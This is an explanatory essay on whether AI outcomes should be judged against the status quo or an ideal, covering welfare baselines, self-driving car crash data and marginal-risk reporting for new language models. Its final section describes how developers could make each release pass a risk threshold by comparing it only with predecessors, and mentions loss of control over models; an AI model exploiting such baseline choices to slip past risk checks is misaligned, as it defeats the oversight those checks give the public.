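# Should AI-enabled outcomes be judged against the status quo or an ideal baseline?

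## What a baseline is and why the verdict can depend on it

A baseline is the situation people compare an outcome with when they call it better, worse, harmful or acceptable. A court that awards damages compares the injured person's condition with what it would have been without the accident. A medical trial compares patients who took a drug with patients who took a placebo. Debates about artificial intelligence have no such settled convention, and the comparison often goes unstated. Two people can agree on every fact about an AI system and still disagree about whether it is a success, because one compares it with the people who did the job before, who made more mistakes, and the other compares it with a better system that would make hardly any.

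The outcomes in dispute range from a single diagnosis to the long-run future of a world with superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in every area. People judge most of these outcomes against either the status quo (the world as it is now) or an ideal (the best outcome achievable in principle, whether or not anyone has a realistic way to reach it). Bargaining theory adds the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if the parties fail to agree. Political philosophy adds the veil of ignorance, in which someone chooses rules as if they did not know which person they would be.

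### One example, four baselines

Suppose that humanity consists of three groups of equal size: leaders, who live in countries that lead in AI; followers, who live in countries that follow; and outsiders, who live in countries with almost no AI industry. Their governments are negotiating over a powerful AI system and considering two policies, P and Q. The numbers measure how well life goes in each group, and for now a 5 means the same thing in every column.

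| | Leaders | Followers | Outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected status quo (nobody adopts the system) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Uncontrolled race (the talks fail) | 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Policy P | 9 | 5 | 3 | 17 |
| Policy Q | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Unreachable ideal | 10 | 9 | 8 | 27 |

The status quo in the first row is "projected" because today's state and its future course are different baselines whenever things are already changing. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, describes a patient with a worsening disease whose doctor slows the decline. The patient is worse off after the treatment than before it, but the treatment did good because the decline would have been faster without it. He concludes that a baseline should hold outside factors constant, as a clinical trial does when it compares treated with untreated patients. Suppose that all three groups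 stand at 7 today, and that ageing populations and a warming climate will bring them down to 4 without the AI system. Policy Q then leaves everyone 2 points below today's level but 1 point above where they would otherwise have been. Immerman's reasoning favours the second comparison. However, the projected status quo is a forecast that nobody can observe, and people with different forecasts will get different verdicts.

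*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) applies the same kind of comparison to AI advice. Its no-AI benchmark is the value of the decision a person would reach after gathering information on their own, and advice is harmful if it leads to a decision worth less than that. The paper shows that such harm cannot occur when the world has only two possible states, but can occur when it has three.

Compared with the projected status quo, Q raises every group from 4 to 5. This makes Q a Pareto improvement, which is a change from a stated baseline that makes someone better off and no one worse off. P is not a Pareto improvement, because the outsiders fall from 4 to 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* points out that most public policies hurt some groups to benefit others, so the Pareto principle alone can rarely rank them. Economists have tried to extend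 the principle by asking whether the winners could compensate the losers.

The disagreement point is the outcome if the talks fail. Every country that can build the system then builds it without restraint, and the result is the race. Compared with the race, P gives the three groups 3, 3 and 2 points more, so everyone gains, but Q leaves the leaders a point worse off. Leaders who can count on 6 points without a deal have no self-interested reason to sign Q, although Q was the policy that made everyone better off under the previous baseline.

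Bargaining theorists have sometimes taken care to distinguish the disagreement point from the status quo, since the two are easy to confuse. In *A New Approach to the Nash Bargaining Problem*, Buoncristiani, Brito and Intriligator (1977) built a model in which the final settlement depends on both. The gap between them depends on what the parties can do to each other. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) observes that where each party's AI system has little effect on anyone else, the parties lose only the gains from cooperation if talks fail. Where the systems do serious damage to others, disagreement is dangerous, as it is here for the followers and outsiders, who drop from 4 to 2 and 1 respectively.

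That drop is also the main reason to distrust the disagreement point as a standard of justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if the disagreement point reflects the parties' relative strength, little room remains for redistribution, and critics find that the resulting "justice as mutual advantage" falls short of even a minimal idea of impartiality. A very bad baseline also makes bad treatment look like a favour. In the philosophy of harm, Immerman gives the example of a man in anger management who chokes someone he would have dismembered without the training. Choking the victim is better than dismembering him, but it is still a terrible thing to do. Similarly, P triples the outsiders' welfare compared with the race but leaves them worse off than if nobody had adopted the system.

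The veil of ignorance is strictly a standpoint rather than a state of affairs, but it works similarly because it removes any advantage a group gets from its present position. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) proposes using it to find principles for AI. The parties choosing the principles know neither their place in society nor their own moral beliefs. In the example, their choice depends on how they treat risk. If they assume an equal chance of being in each group and compare averages, as John Harsanyi proposed, they choose P, which averages about 5.7, over Q, which averages 5. If they compare the worst positions, as John Rawls did, they choose Q, where the worst position is 5, over P, where it is 3.

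Measured against the ideal, P scores 17 of a possible 27 points, or 63%, and Q scores 56%. P is ahead again, but both look poor. Knowing that both fall well short probably doesn't help a negotiator, since no one at the table can offer the ideal. It may matter more to someone deciding whether to keep looking for a third policy.

### When the baseline drops out

For one important rule none of this matters. Suppose that a decision-maker ranks options by total welfare. Write u_i(x) for the welfare of group i under option x, and b_i for its welfare at the baseline. The total gain from the baseline is

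Σ (u_i(x) − b_i) = Σ u_i(x) − Σ b_i.

The last term does not contain x, so it is the same for every option and cannot change their order. P's total gain over the projected status quo is 5 and Q's is 3. Over the race, the gains are 8 and 6. P falls short of the ideal by 10 and Q by 12. P leads by 2 in each case, and would lead by 2 against any other baseline.

Conversely, Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999) prove in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* that ranking options by total welfare is the only ranking with three properties. It does not change when two people's welfare levels are swapped, it prefers any option that is better for everybody, and it does not change when a constant is added to each person's welfare. The constant can differ between people but must be the same for a given person in every option. Subtracting a baseline is a change of this kind.

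This example can show how the proof works, using an imaginary policy V that gives (6, 5.5, 5.5) and has the same total as P. Subtracting 6 from the leaders' number, 5 from the followers' and 3 from the outsiders' under both policies turns P into (3, 0, 0) and V into (0, 0.5, 2.5). Impartiality allows us to reorder V's numbers as (2.5, 0.5, 0). Subtracting another 2.5 from the first position under both policies leaves (0.5, 0, 0) for P and (0, 0.5, 0) for V. These are the same distribution with two groups swapped, so P and V must tie. V is better than Q for every group, so anyone who accepts all the properties must also accept that P beats Q.

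So any other rule that treats people alike and respects unanimity will rank some options differently when the baseline changes. For example, a rule might favour the policy with the better result for whichever group gains least. Measured from the projected status quo, the smallest gain is −1 under P and 1 under Q, so Q wins. Measured from the race, it is 2 under P and −1 under Q, so P wins.

The baseline cancels out only if it is the same for every option, and in practice people get this wrong. Someone who measures P against today's 7s and Q against the projected 4s will report a loss of 4 points for P and a gain of 3 for Q, but Q's apparent advantage is an artefact of switching baselines. Adding up gains and losses also assumes that a point gained in one group is comparable with a point lost in another. The Pareto test doesn't need this assumption, because it depends only on whether each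 group rises or falls.

Expressing outcomes as percentages of an ideal requires an even stronger assumption, that the scale has a meaningful zero. If the same scale started ten points lower, P would reach 82% of the ideal and Q 79%. Their order would stay the same, but the claim "63% of what was possible" would no longer hold. One candidate for a meaningful zero comes from population ethics, whose convention Blackorby and colleagues follow. It sets zero at the level where a life is neither worth living nor worse than nothing for the person who lives it.

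### Rules that keep the baseline in play

The choice of baseline matters most plainly when each group can veto any policy that would leave it worse off than the baseline. If the baseline is the projected status quo, Q passes and P fails, but if it is the race, the results are reversed. Similarly, a rule that admits any policy reaching 60% of the ideal admits P and excludes Q.

John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem multiplies the parties' gains from the disagreement point, so the baseline does not cancel out of the comparison as it does when gains are added. With a starting point of zero for everyone, P scores 9 × 5 × 3 = 135 and Q scores 125. With a starting point of 2 for everyone, P scores 7 × 3 × 1 = 21 and Q scores 27. The ranking reverses even though both policies leave all three groups better off than either starting point.

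Giving losses extra weight has the same effect, because the baseline determines what counts as a loss. Against the projected status quo, P brings gains of 6 and a loss of 1, while Q brings gains of 3, so Q comes out ahead if a lost point counts for more than three gained points. Against the race baseline, P comes out ahead whatever the extra weight, because the only loss is the one the leaders take under Q.

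Then there is harm, which carries a baseline inside its meaning. Philosophers mostly explain it with a counterfactual: an event harms someone only if that person would have been better off without it. Adam Wingårdh, who argues against such accounts in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), still calls them the dominant ones. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, add an explicit default. On their definition an event harms a person if two conditions hold:

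- the person's utility in the actual outcome is below a default level d;
- the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

A diner considers tipping a waiter but keeps the money. The waiter would have been better off with the tip, so the second condition holds wherever this happens. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, the default includes the tip, so the diner has harmed the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, the same act with the same consequences does not harm the waiter. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a merit and offer no general method for choosing the default, d. Under their test, P harms the outsiders if the default is 4 but not if it is 1.

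Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), measure from a default action instead, such as following clinical guidelines. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who follows the guidelines would then never count as harming a patient, even one who has a rare and violent allergic reaction to the drug. Richens and colleagues reply that the default-utility test labels some harmless actions as harmful. The choice between the two approaches probably depends on whether one is assessing the decision or its result, but both require an argument for the chosen default.

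### Best, acceptable, and open to complaint

Much of the confusion about baselines comes from treating separate questions as one. Deciding which option is best requires ranking the available options. These include the projected status quo if doing without the system is possible, but not an unreachable ideal. Deciding whether an option is acceptable requires a minimum standard, which several options may meet, including some that are far from the best. Deciding whether a particular person or group has a complaint requires asking what they could fairly expect.

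The answers can differ without contradiction. P is the best available policy by total welfare, but the outsiders may still have a complaint about it if they could fairly expect the 4 they would have had without the system. Under Q, the leaders could point out that they would have had 6 in a race, though it is hard to see why they were owed the gains from a race that ruins others.

Beckers and colleagues describe a dispute in a hospital. An AI system reads brain scans more accurately than humans do overall, but it misses one patient's operable tumour, and the patient dies. Both sides accept that a human would probably have caught it. The hospital says that using the system is the optimal policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. The family compares the death with what would have happened if a human had read the scan. Beckers and colleagues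 model this as a disagreement about the default. The hospital and the family also seem to be answering different questions, since the best policy on average can leave a particular patient with a legitimate grievance.

Their case of a self-driving car shows that the verdict can also depend on which alternatives are listed. To avoid a stationary vehicle, the car steers into the safety fence and injures its driver. The injury is scored at 0.5, the worse collision it avoided at 0, and an escape without injury at 1, which is also the default. If the car could only hit the fence or do nothing, it harmed the driver, but the manufacturer can answer that the alternative was worse. The driver replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would then have steered clear. If he is right about his driving, the manufacturer's answer fails.

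People can disagree about what makes an arrangement acceptable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes two standards. One requires that everyone benefit relative to a fair starting position. The other is more demanding and requires that an AI system's goals be justified to each person on grounds that none could reasonably reject. The first standard can't be applied without a baseline, while the second leaves more room to argue about whether the baseline was fair.

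### Baseline hell

People who want to avoid that argument tend to look for a baseline that is neutral by default, but sometimes there isn't one. Hills (2020), in *Anti-discrimination law in Baseline Hell*, uses the title phrase for situations in which people disagree so much about who is entitled to what that any change can pass for either the exercise of a right or the invasion of one. One example is the American case *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby*, in which an employer with religious objections won an exemption from covering contraception in its employees' health insurance. If the baseline is the health-care law that required the coverage, the employer took something from its workers, but if it is the statute protecting religious freedom, the workers were claiming money that the employer was entitled to keep. Calling either side's loss "harm" therefore assumes that one of these baselines is the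 right one, which is what the two sides dispute.

Doing nothing is usually taken as the neutral baseline. Immerman defends a version of this view, in which an action harms someone if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing to them. This works well when one person pushes another, but it is much less clear what "nothing" would be for an institution. Cass Sunstein argued that the early twentieth-century US Supreme Court wrongly treated government inaction as its baseline in constitutional cases, though *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy* disputes this historical claim.

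Grimmelmann, Reid and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Generative Baseline Hell and the Regulation of Machine-Learning Foundation Models*, apply the problem to generative AI and argue that the goals of such systems "fundamentally must be chosen, not found". They discuss Google's Gemini, which had produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943. Critics blamed the system prompt, the text that Google added to each user's request, and some seemed to assume that the model would be neutral without it. They reply that the model would then only reflect the developer's other choices about training data, model design and whose ratings to train on. A model that draws almost every doctor as a white man because its training data under-represent other doctors is no more neutral than one instructed to vary its pictures.

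Saying that a model should give users what they want doesn't settle much either. A user who asks for a picture of a doctor may want the stereotype or something closer to the actual profession. Even a commitment to political balance can mean several things. A model could express each view as often as the population holds it, take whichever side the user prefers, or lay out the range of reasonable opinion every time.

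Some baselines are still better than others. Immerman's patient shows that a before-and-after comparison can be the wrong one, and Grimmelmann and colleagues think workable standards for AI exist where the task is specific enough. A chatbot deployed by a school as a history tutor fails if it shows racially diverse Nazi soldiers, even when a pupil asks for them, because its job is to be historically accurate. They see no comparable test for a general-purpose chatbot, whose only job is to talk with users.

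## Judging self-driving cars against human drivers or near-perfect safety

Self-driving cars are probably the easiest case for studying the choice of baseline, because crashes can be counted and there are long-running records for human drivers. More than 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. A self-driving car could make many mistakes and still be safer than human drivers, so a regulator who compares it with them may approve it years earlier than a regulator who wants a car that hardly ever crashes.

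### The cost of waiting

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the policy institute RAND estimated how many lives could be lost by waiting for safer self-driving cars. They compared allowing sales to consumers once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. RAND explains that users of the model supply the assumptions about how fast self-driving cars will spread and improve, how much traffic will grow, and how safe ordinary cars will be. The model then calculates road deaths each year with and without self-driving cars.

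Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. Early introduction saved more lives in most of them over the near term and in all of them over the long term. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two:

| | Early introduction | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety advantage at launch | 10% | about 90% |
| Advantage reaches about 90% | 2035 | 2040 |
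| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Both policies save lives compared with the projected status quo, a future without self-driving cars, but waiting saves 520,000 fewer than the early policy. Kalra called waiting a case of "the perfect being the enemy of the good", a mistake economists call the nirvana fallacy.

A stripped-down version of the calculation shows where the gap comes from. If self-driving cars change neither the amount of traffic nor the safety of other cars, then

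lives saved in a year = D × a × s,

where D is the number of deaths without the cars, a is their share of the miles and s is their safety advantage. Suppose that D is constant and that a and s rise in straight lines between the dates in the table. Over the fifty years, early introduction avoids 21 years' worth of road deaths and waiting avoids 10.8. That is close to RAND's ratio, so the simple version seems to capture what matters. Only 3 of the 21 years' worth come before 2040. Most of the gap opens later, when both policies have near-perfect cars on the road but one has a twenty-year head start in adoption.

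The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that a ban on early sales would delay near-perfect cars until 2040. Kalra and Groves argued that the cars improve by driving, and that small test fleets gather experience slowly. If developers could have reached 90% by 2025 with test fleets alone, waiting would have done slightly better than early introduction in the simple version (21.6 against 21), because buyers adopt near-perfect cars faster. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded a self-driving company, and said this did not influence the report.

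Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, the same year as in RAND's early scenario. But it was a taxi service, and it grew slowly. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles in total without a human driver. That is less than a hundredth of one percent of the roughly 3.2 trillion miles Americans drive in a single year. In the straight-line version of RAND's scenario, self-driving cars would account for 12% of all miles by now.

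Safety, however, has improved faster than in the scenario, which would make the cars about 42% safer than humans in 2026. Waymo's measured figures are well above that. A small fleet evidently improved faster than Kalra and Groves expected, which weakens their argument that the cars need mass adoption to improve, although Waymo did much of its learning on public roads.

Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the right policy was probably somewhere between the two extremes. The backlash that followed was narrower. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Both programmes shut down, while Waymo continued operating.

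### The crash record

The best independent comparison so far is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body. Operators of driverless cars had to report almost any contact to the federal government, including a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. To make the data comparable, the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police about each one. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of them.

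That left 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, a figure that excludes motorways because Waymo did not use them. Waymo's crash rate was therefore 68% lower.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate relative to human drivers (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
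| With a nonfatal injury | 14 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Waymo hits the car in front | 2 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Waymo is hit from behind | 13 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Side or angle collision | 23 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

The poor result in the cyclist row is based on three crashes, which are too few to judge by. Waymo's newer, larger dataset has 9 crashes with injured cyclists, compared with the 65 predicted by its human benchmark. Overall, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 82% figure is based on roughly 180 crashes, so chance variation in that count alone would give an interval of about 79% to 85%.

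Neither dataset is enough to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths. At the human rate, 50 million miles would produce about one fatal crash, so a record of zero is weak evidence that the cars have a lower one. Waymo still considers its mileage too low to compare deaths separately.

Waymo is also the only operator that publishes enough mileage to calculate a crash rate. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, instead compares the mix of crashes, which requires no mileage and so can include every US operator. Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large depending on the definitions. In the more severe rear-end collisions, driverless cars hit another vehicle about an eighth as often as they were hit, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common. Driverless cars could have a different mix of crashes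 and still crash more overall, so Jang's result supports the pattern in Waymo's data but cannot establish that the other companies' cars are safe.

About half of the driverless cars in these crashes were empty, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person who can get hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity. Having fewer people at risk benefits the public, but it isn't evidence of better driving. Waymo points out that its reduction in crashes where an airbag opens is also 82%, a measure that doesn't depend on anyone being inside the car.

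### Which human driver?

Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. The benchmark therefore measures how people drive on average, not how well a person can drive. Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, estimated the difference using a study that recorded over 3,500 American drivers on video. Drivers who were sober, rested, cautious and attentive accounted for 18.7% of the driving but only 12.3% of the crashes. The crash rate for all driving was therefore about 1.5 times the rate for this "model" driving (18.7 / 12.3).

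The next table applies his ratios to the 68% reduction. The resulting estimates are rough because his data include bumps too minor to report, and the ratios may differ for serious crashes.

| Human benchmark | Crashes per million miles | Waymo's reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 20.2 | 68% |
| Sober, rested, cautious and attentive | 13.5 | 52% |
| With a child in the rear seat | 6.7 | 4% |

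Nearly all of the improvement from the first row to the second comes from attention. Excluding only drunk drivers lowers the rate from 20.2 to 20.1, though drinking probably matters much more for deaths. In the last row, given the statistical uncertainty in the 68%, Waymo could have anywhere from 25% fewer crashes to 20% more than people driving with a child in the back. This estimate is fragile, but it suggests that many people can drive about as safely as these cars when they have a strong enough reason to.

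Comparing self-driving cars only with newer human-driven cars changes the result less. Waymo cites an insurance-claims study, done with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models.

Location can matter more than any of this. In its human benchmark, Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes go unreported and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues do neither. Dividing their human injury rates by 0.68 to correct for underreporting gives 1.96 per million miles in Phoenix and 2.54 in Los Angeles, almost identical to Waymo's 1.95 and 2.49. In San Francisco, however, their corrected rate is 1.87 and Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. This is probably mainly because the IIHS figure used by Teoh and colleagues covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while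 Waymo's cars drive mostly in the dense city.

Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, which is 90% below its own benchmark but only 64% below the corrected IIHS rate. Waymo's benchmark seems better for estimating the effect of replacing a taxi ride across the city. But a company makes many small decisions when it builds its own benchmark, so the San Francisco figure deserves an independent check.

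### What the law asks for

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses two baselines. It requires the government to write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and Britain's roads will be safer than they would otherwise have been. The second condition compares safety with the projected status quo. The first is stricter because it excludes drunk and distracted drivers, and it draws on the test that British courts apply to motorists accused of careless driving. The Act sets no number, but Goodall's figures suggest that a car would need about a third fewer crashes than average to meet the stricter condition.

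The European Union's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to consider accident data, competent and careful manual driving, and the state of the technology when setting safety targets. The rules give an indicative limit of one death per ten million hours of operation. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is one death per 300 million miles, compared with one per 88 million miles on US roads in 2018.

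The United States had no comparable threshold when Goodall wrote. The federal regulator can order a manufacturer to fix defects that pose an "unreasonable risk", but that phrase doesn't specify a baseline. The regulator has required crash reports since 2021. In 2025 it brought the reporting threshold for minor damage closer to the one for police reports, but operators still don't have to disclose their mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the present system could not keep track of a large expansion.

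### How safe people want the cars to be

The public tends to want self-driving cars to be much safer than these laws require. In a survey reviewed by Goodall, Liu and colleagues asked 499 residents of Tianjin, China, what death rate they would accept, some for human-driven cars and others for self-driving ones. Half of those asked about human drivers would accept 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles, but half of those asked about self-driving cars would accept only 0.028, about a seventh as many.

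Even this result depends on the baseline. Compared with the actual US rate of 1.13, respondents seem to have wanted self-driving cars to be 98% safer than human drivers. But the questionnaire gave them a US rate about a quarter of the true one. Compared with that figure, they wanted self-driving cars to be 90% safer and human drivers to be 27% safer, so they were dissatisfied with the status quo too.

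To avoid tiny numbers, Nees asked 504 Americans where a self-driving car should rank among human drivers. Most wanted it between the 95th and 99th percentiles. Goodall notes that many people never crash in their lives, so a car at the 99th percentile might not be allowed to crash at all. Ranking cars against human drivers would then mean holding them to an ideal baseline.

In the same survey, 81% of respondents rated themselves as safer than the median driver. In *How safe is safe enough?* (2021), Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan report three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants. They attribute the extreme safety demands to people's tendency to think they drive better than average and to a general distrust of algorithms. Both proved hard to change.

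The first cause needn't involve attachment to the status quo. Someone who really does drive as carefully as a parent with a child in the back would gain little from a car that is 68% safer than average. If people who reason this way are mistaken, they are mistaken about their own driving. However, this reasoning only bears on whether they should ride in such a car themselves. Pedestrians face whichever drivers are on the road, so the average is the right comparison for them.

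### The reversal test

Status quo bias is a preference for an option merely because it is the existing one. *The Reversal Test* (2006), by Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, proposes a way to detect it. If someone thinks it would be bad either to increase or to decrease some quantity, they need to explain why the present amount happens to be about right. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely explanation for their view.

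Suppose cars with Waymo's record do a tenth of the driving in a city that would have 100 crashes a week if humans did all of it. At the IIHS ratio, the city has about 93. Raising the cars' share to half would reduce crashes to 66, and removing the cars would return them to 100. A resident who opposes both changes has to explain why a tenth is a better share than either half or none.

Most cities have no driverless cars, so nobody there can propose having fewer. Bostrom and Ord's second version, the double reversal test, works better for these cities. In a hypothetical city, a new phone app distracts drivers so badly that crashes rise from 100 to 150 a week. The city then admits driverless cars, which would crash 32 times a week if they did all the city's driving. It admits enough of them to do 42% of the driving, which brings crashes back to 100 a week. A year later the app disappears. Crashes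 then fall to about 71 a week if the city keeps the driverless cars, but stay at 100 if it bans them.

Few people would vote for the ban. But then it is hard to see why the city should have refused the cars before the app arrived, since the choice was also between 71 and 100 crashes then. The same objection applies to a person who insists on cars that are 90% safer and rejects ones that are 68% safer.

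Bostrom and Ord did not claim that every preference for the status quo fails the test. Change can have transition costs, or risks that a simple comparison leaves out. A critic of driverless cars can pass the test by pointing to such a cost or risk, but not by answering only that things are fine as they are.

### Reasons to ask for more

One such reason is that the cars will injure some people whom a human driver would have spared, so once the crashes have happened they are not a Pareto improvement, even if total injuries fall by four fifths. The family in the hospital dispute described earlier had a similar complaint. But before anyone knows who will crash, most groups seem to face a lower risk than before, since Waymo's data show large reductions for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. The complaint therefore seems a good argument for compensation but a weak one for a ban that would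 leave more people injured.

The risk of correlated failure is harder to dismiss. Human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time, while a faulty software update could affect every car in a fleet on the same day. Past crash rates are weak evidence about this risk, particularly because Waymo's figures pool many software versions. Suppose that all US driving moved to one system and that deaths fell by 68%, saving about 25,000 lives a year. A software failure that killed 100,000 people would cancel the gain only if it happened at least once every four years. That seems very unlikely, but nobody has measured the probability. In the meantime, gradual expansion limits the damage, and a city can withdraw a fleet that goes wrong, whereas people may not get a second chance with superintelligence.

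People may also reasonably want someone to answer for a death, but a driverless car has no driver to prosecute. This question arises in 10 of the 64 crashes in the IIHS data, where Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor. The UK Act deals with it by making a company legally responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives and by protecting the person in the seat from prosecution for the driving. A gap in responsibility is a reason to pass such a law before deployment, but it isn't obvious how making the cars even safer would close that gap.

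The last worry is that a low standard removes the pressure to improve. A company that only has to beat the average driver by 10% could stop there, and the public might get used to a death rate that better engineering could have halved. So far, competition and the fear of ending up like Cruise have apparently been enough to prevent this. But Waymo's reduction in crash rate relative to human drivers has not grown much. In 2017, Teoh and Kidd estimated the reduction at 64% for the Google project, although Waymo has since expanded to new cities and removed the safety drivers its cars had then.

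A regulator can respond to this without delaying the first cars. It could approve vehicles once they match a careful and competent driver, then raise the requirement as the best systems improve, so a car good enough for approval in 2026 might not be in 2032. The EU's reference to the state of the technology is already a step toward this approach. Near-perfect safety would then be a target for cars already on the road, and saving the half a million lives in RAND's estimate would not require reaching it first.

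## Releasing a new AI model when risky models already exist

The developer of a new language model has to decide whether the baseline should include the many models people can already use, some of which are dangerous. The choice is less clear than for a self-driving car, which replaces a human driver and so has human driving as an obvious baseline. The possible harms are also far larger than a road crash, since developers worry that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, or that people could lose control of the model itself.

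Marginal risk is the risk a new model adds to a stated baseline, whereas absolute risk is the total. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the London research centre GovAI, points out that marginal risk is generally easier to measure. Catastrophes are rare, so nobody can estimate their yearly rate from past cases. But researchers can test whether people do better at a dangerous kind of task with a model than without it.

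### Uplift studies

Researchers call such a test an uplift study. They randomly assign participants to a group that can use the model and a control group that can't, give everyone the same task, and compare the success rates. The difference between the two rates, or their ratio, is the uplift.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports an experiment from the summer of 2025 in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus. One group could use language models, while the control group had only the internet. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of the group with models and 6.6% of the control group. The models may have helped more with single steps. For example, 69% of the group with models succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the control group, though a gap of that size could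 be chance (p = 0.059). Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that access to a model multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

That interval runs from a moderate hindrance to well over a doubling, so the trial rules out a dramatic effect but still leaves room for a worrying one. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have come out since.

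Getting from uplift to risk takes further assumptions. In the simplest version,

added harm per year = n × (p₁ − p₀) × h,

where n is the number of attempts per year, p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without the model, and h is the harm from one success. An uplift study estimates only the part in brackets. The other two numbers come from expert judgement, and a model that makes an attack look feasible might increase n as well.

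### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

The control group in an uplift study is the baseline, so the result depends heavily on which tools its members may use. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) define a pre-AI baseline as a world without modern AI systems, for example one with only the technology of 2023, and a post-AI baseline as a world that includes the riskiest models already available.

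Suppose that 10% of people complete a task with a search engine, 18% with the best existing model, and 20% with a new model. The new model doubles the success rate compared with the pre-AI baseline, but adds only 2 percentage points compared with the best existing model. A government needs the first comparison to assess how dangerous AI has become, while a developer needs the second to assess what its own release will change.

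Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline applies. They worry that developers will drift towards post-AI baselines, under which each model can look safe even as the total risk becomes unacceptable.

For example, suppose a rule forbids any release that adds more than 1 percentage point to the annual risk of a catastrophe. Ten models then come out one after another, and each adds 0.5 points.

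| Release | Added to its predecessor's risk | Total above the pre-AI baseline | Passes against predecessor? | Passes against pre-AI baseline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 2nd | 0.5 | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| 3rd | 0.5 | 1.5 | Yes | No |
| 10th | 0.5 | 5.0 | Yes | No |

Every release easily passes when judged against its predecessor, but the third release already fails against the pre-AI baseline. Over twenty years, an extra risk of 0.5% a year amounts to about 10%, and one of 5% a year to 64%.

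Tightening the limit doesn't help much, because developers can spread the same increase over more releases. With a limit of 0.4 points, thirteen releases could reach the same total without breaking it. If five companies made two of the ten releases each, each could truthfully say it had added only 1 point.

Small steps are also nearly impossible to detect. If the control group in an uplift study succeeds 10% of the time, researchers need roughly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%, and about 58,000 to have the same chance of detecting a rise to 10.5%. A developer that compares each model only with the one before will therefore keep finding no significant difference, even if ten such small rises add up to an increase that a study with 700 people in each group would probably detect.

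The post-AI baseline is still useful for some purposes. Once nine models are out and nobody can withdraw them, blocking the tenth prevents 0.5 points of risk, and promising a reduction of 5 points would mislead the public. The pre-AI baseline also gets harder to use over time. Attackers and defenders both have AI now, so cancelling a release would not bring back the world of 2023. But the pre-AI baseline is still the right one for judging whether the whole series of releases was acceptable. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and be ready to reduce total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

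### What the developers' policies allow

By October 2025, thirteen AI organisations had published safety frameworks describing the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards they plan to apply. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these organisations compare, or might compare, their own models with competitors'.

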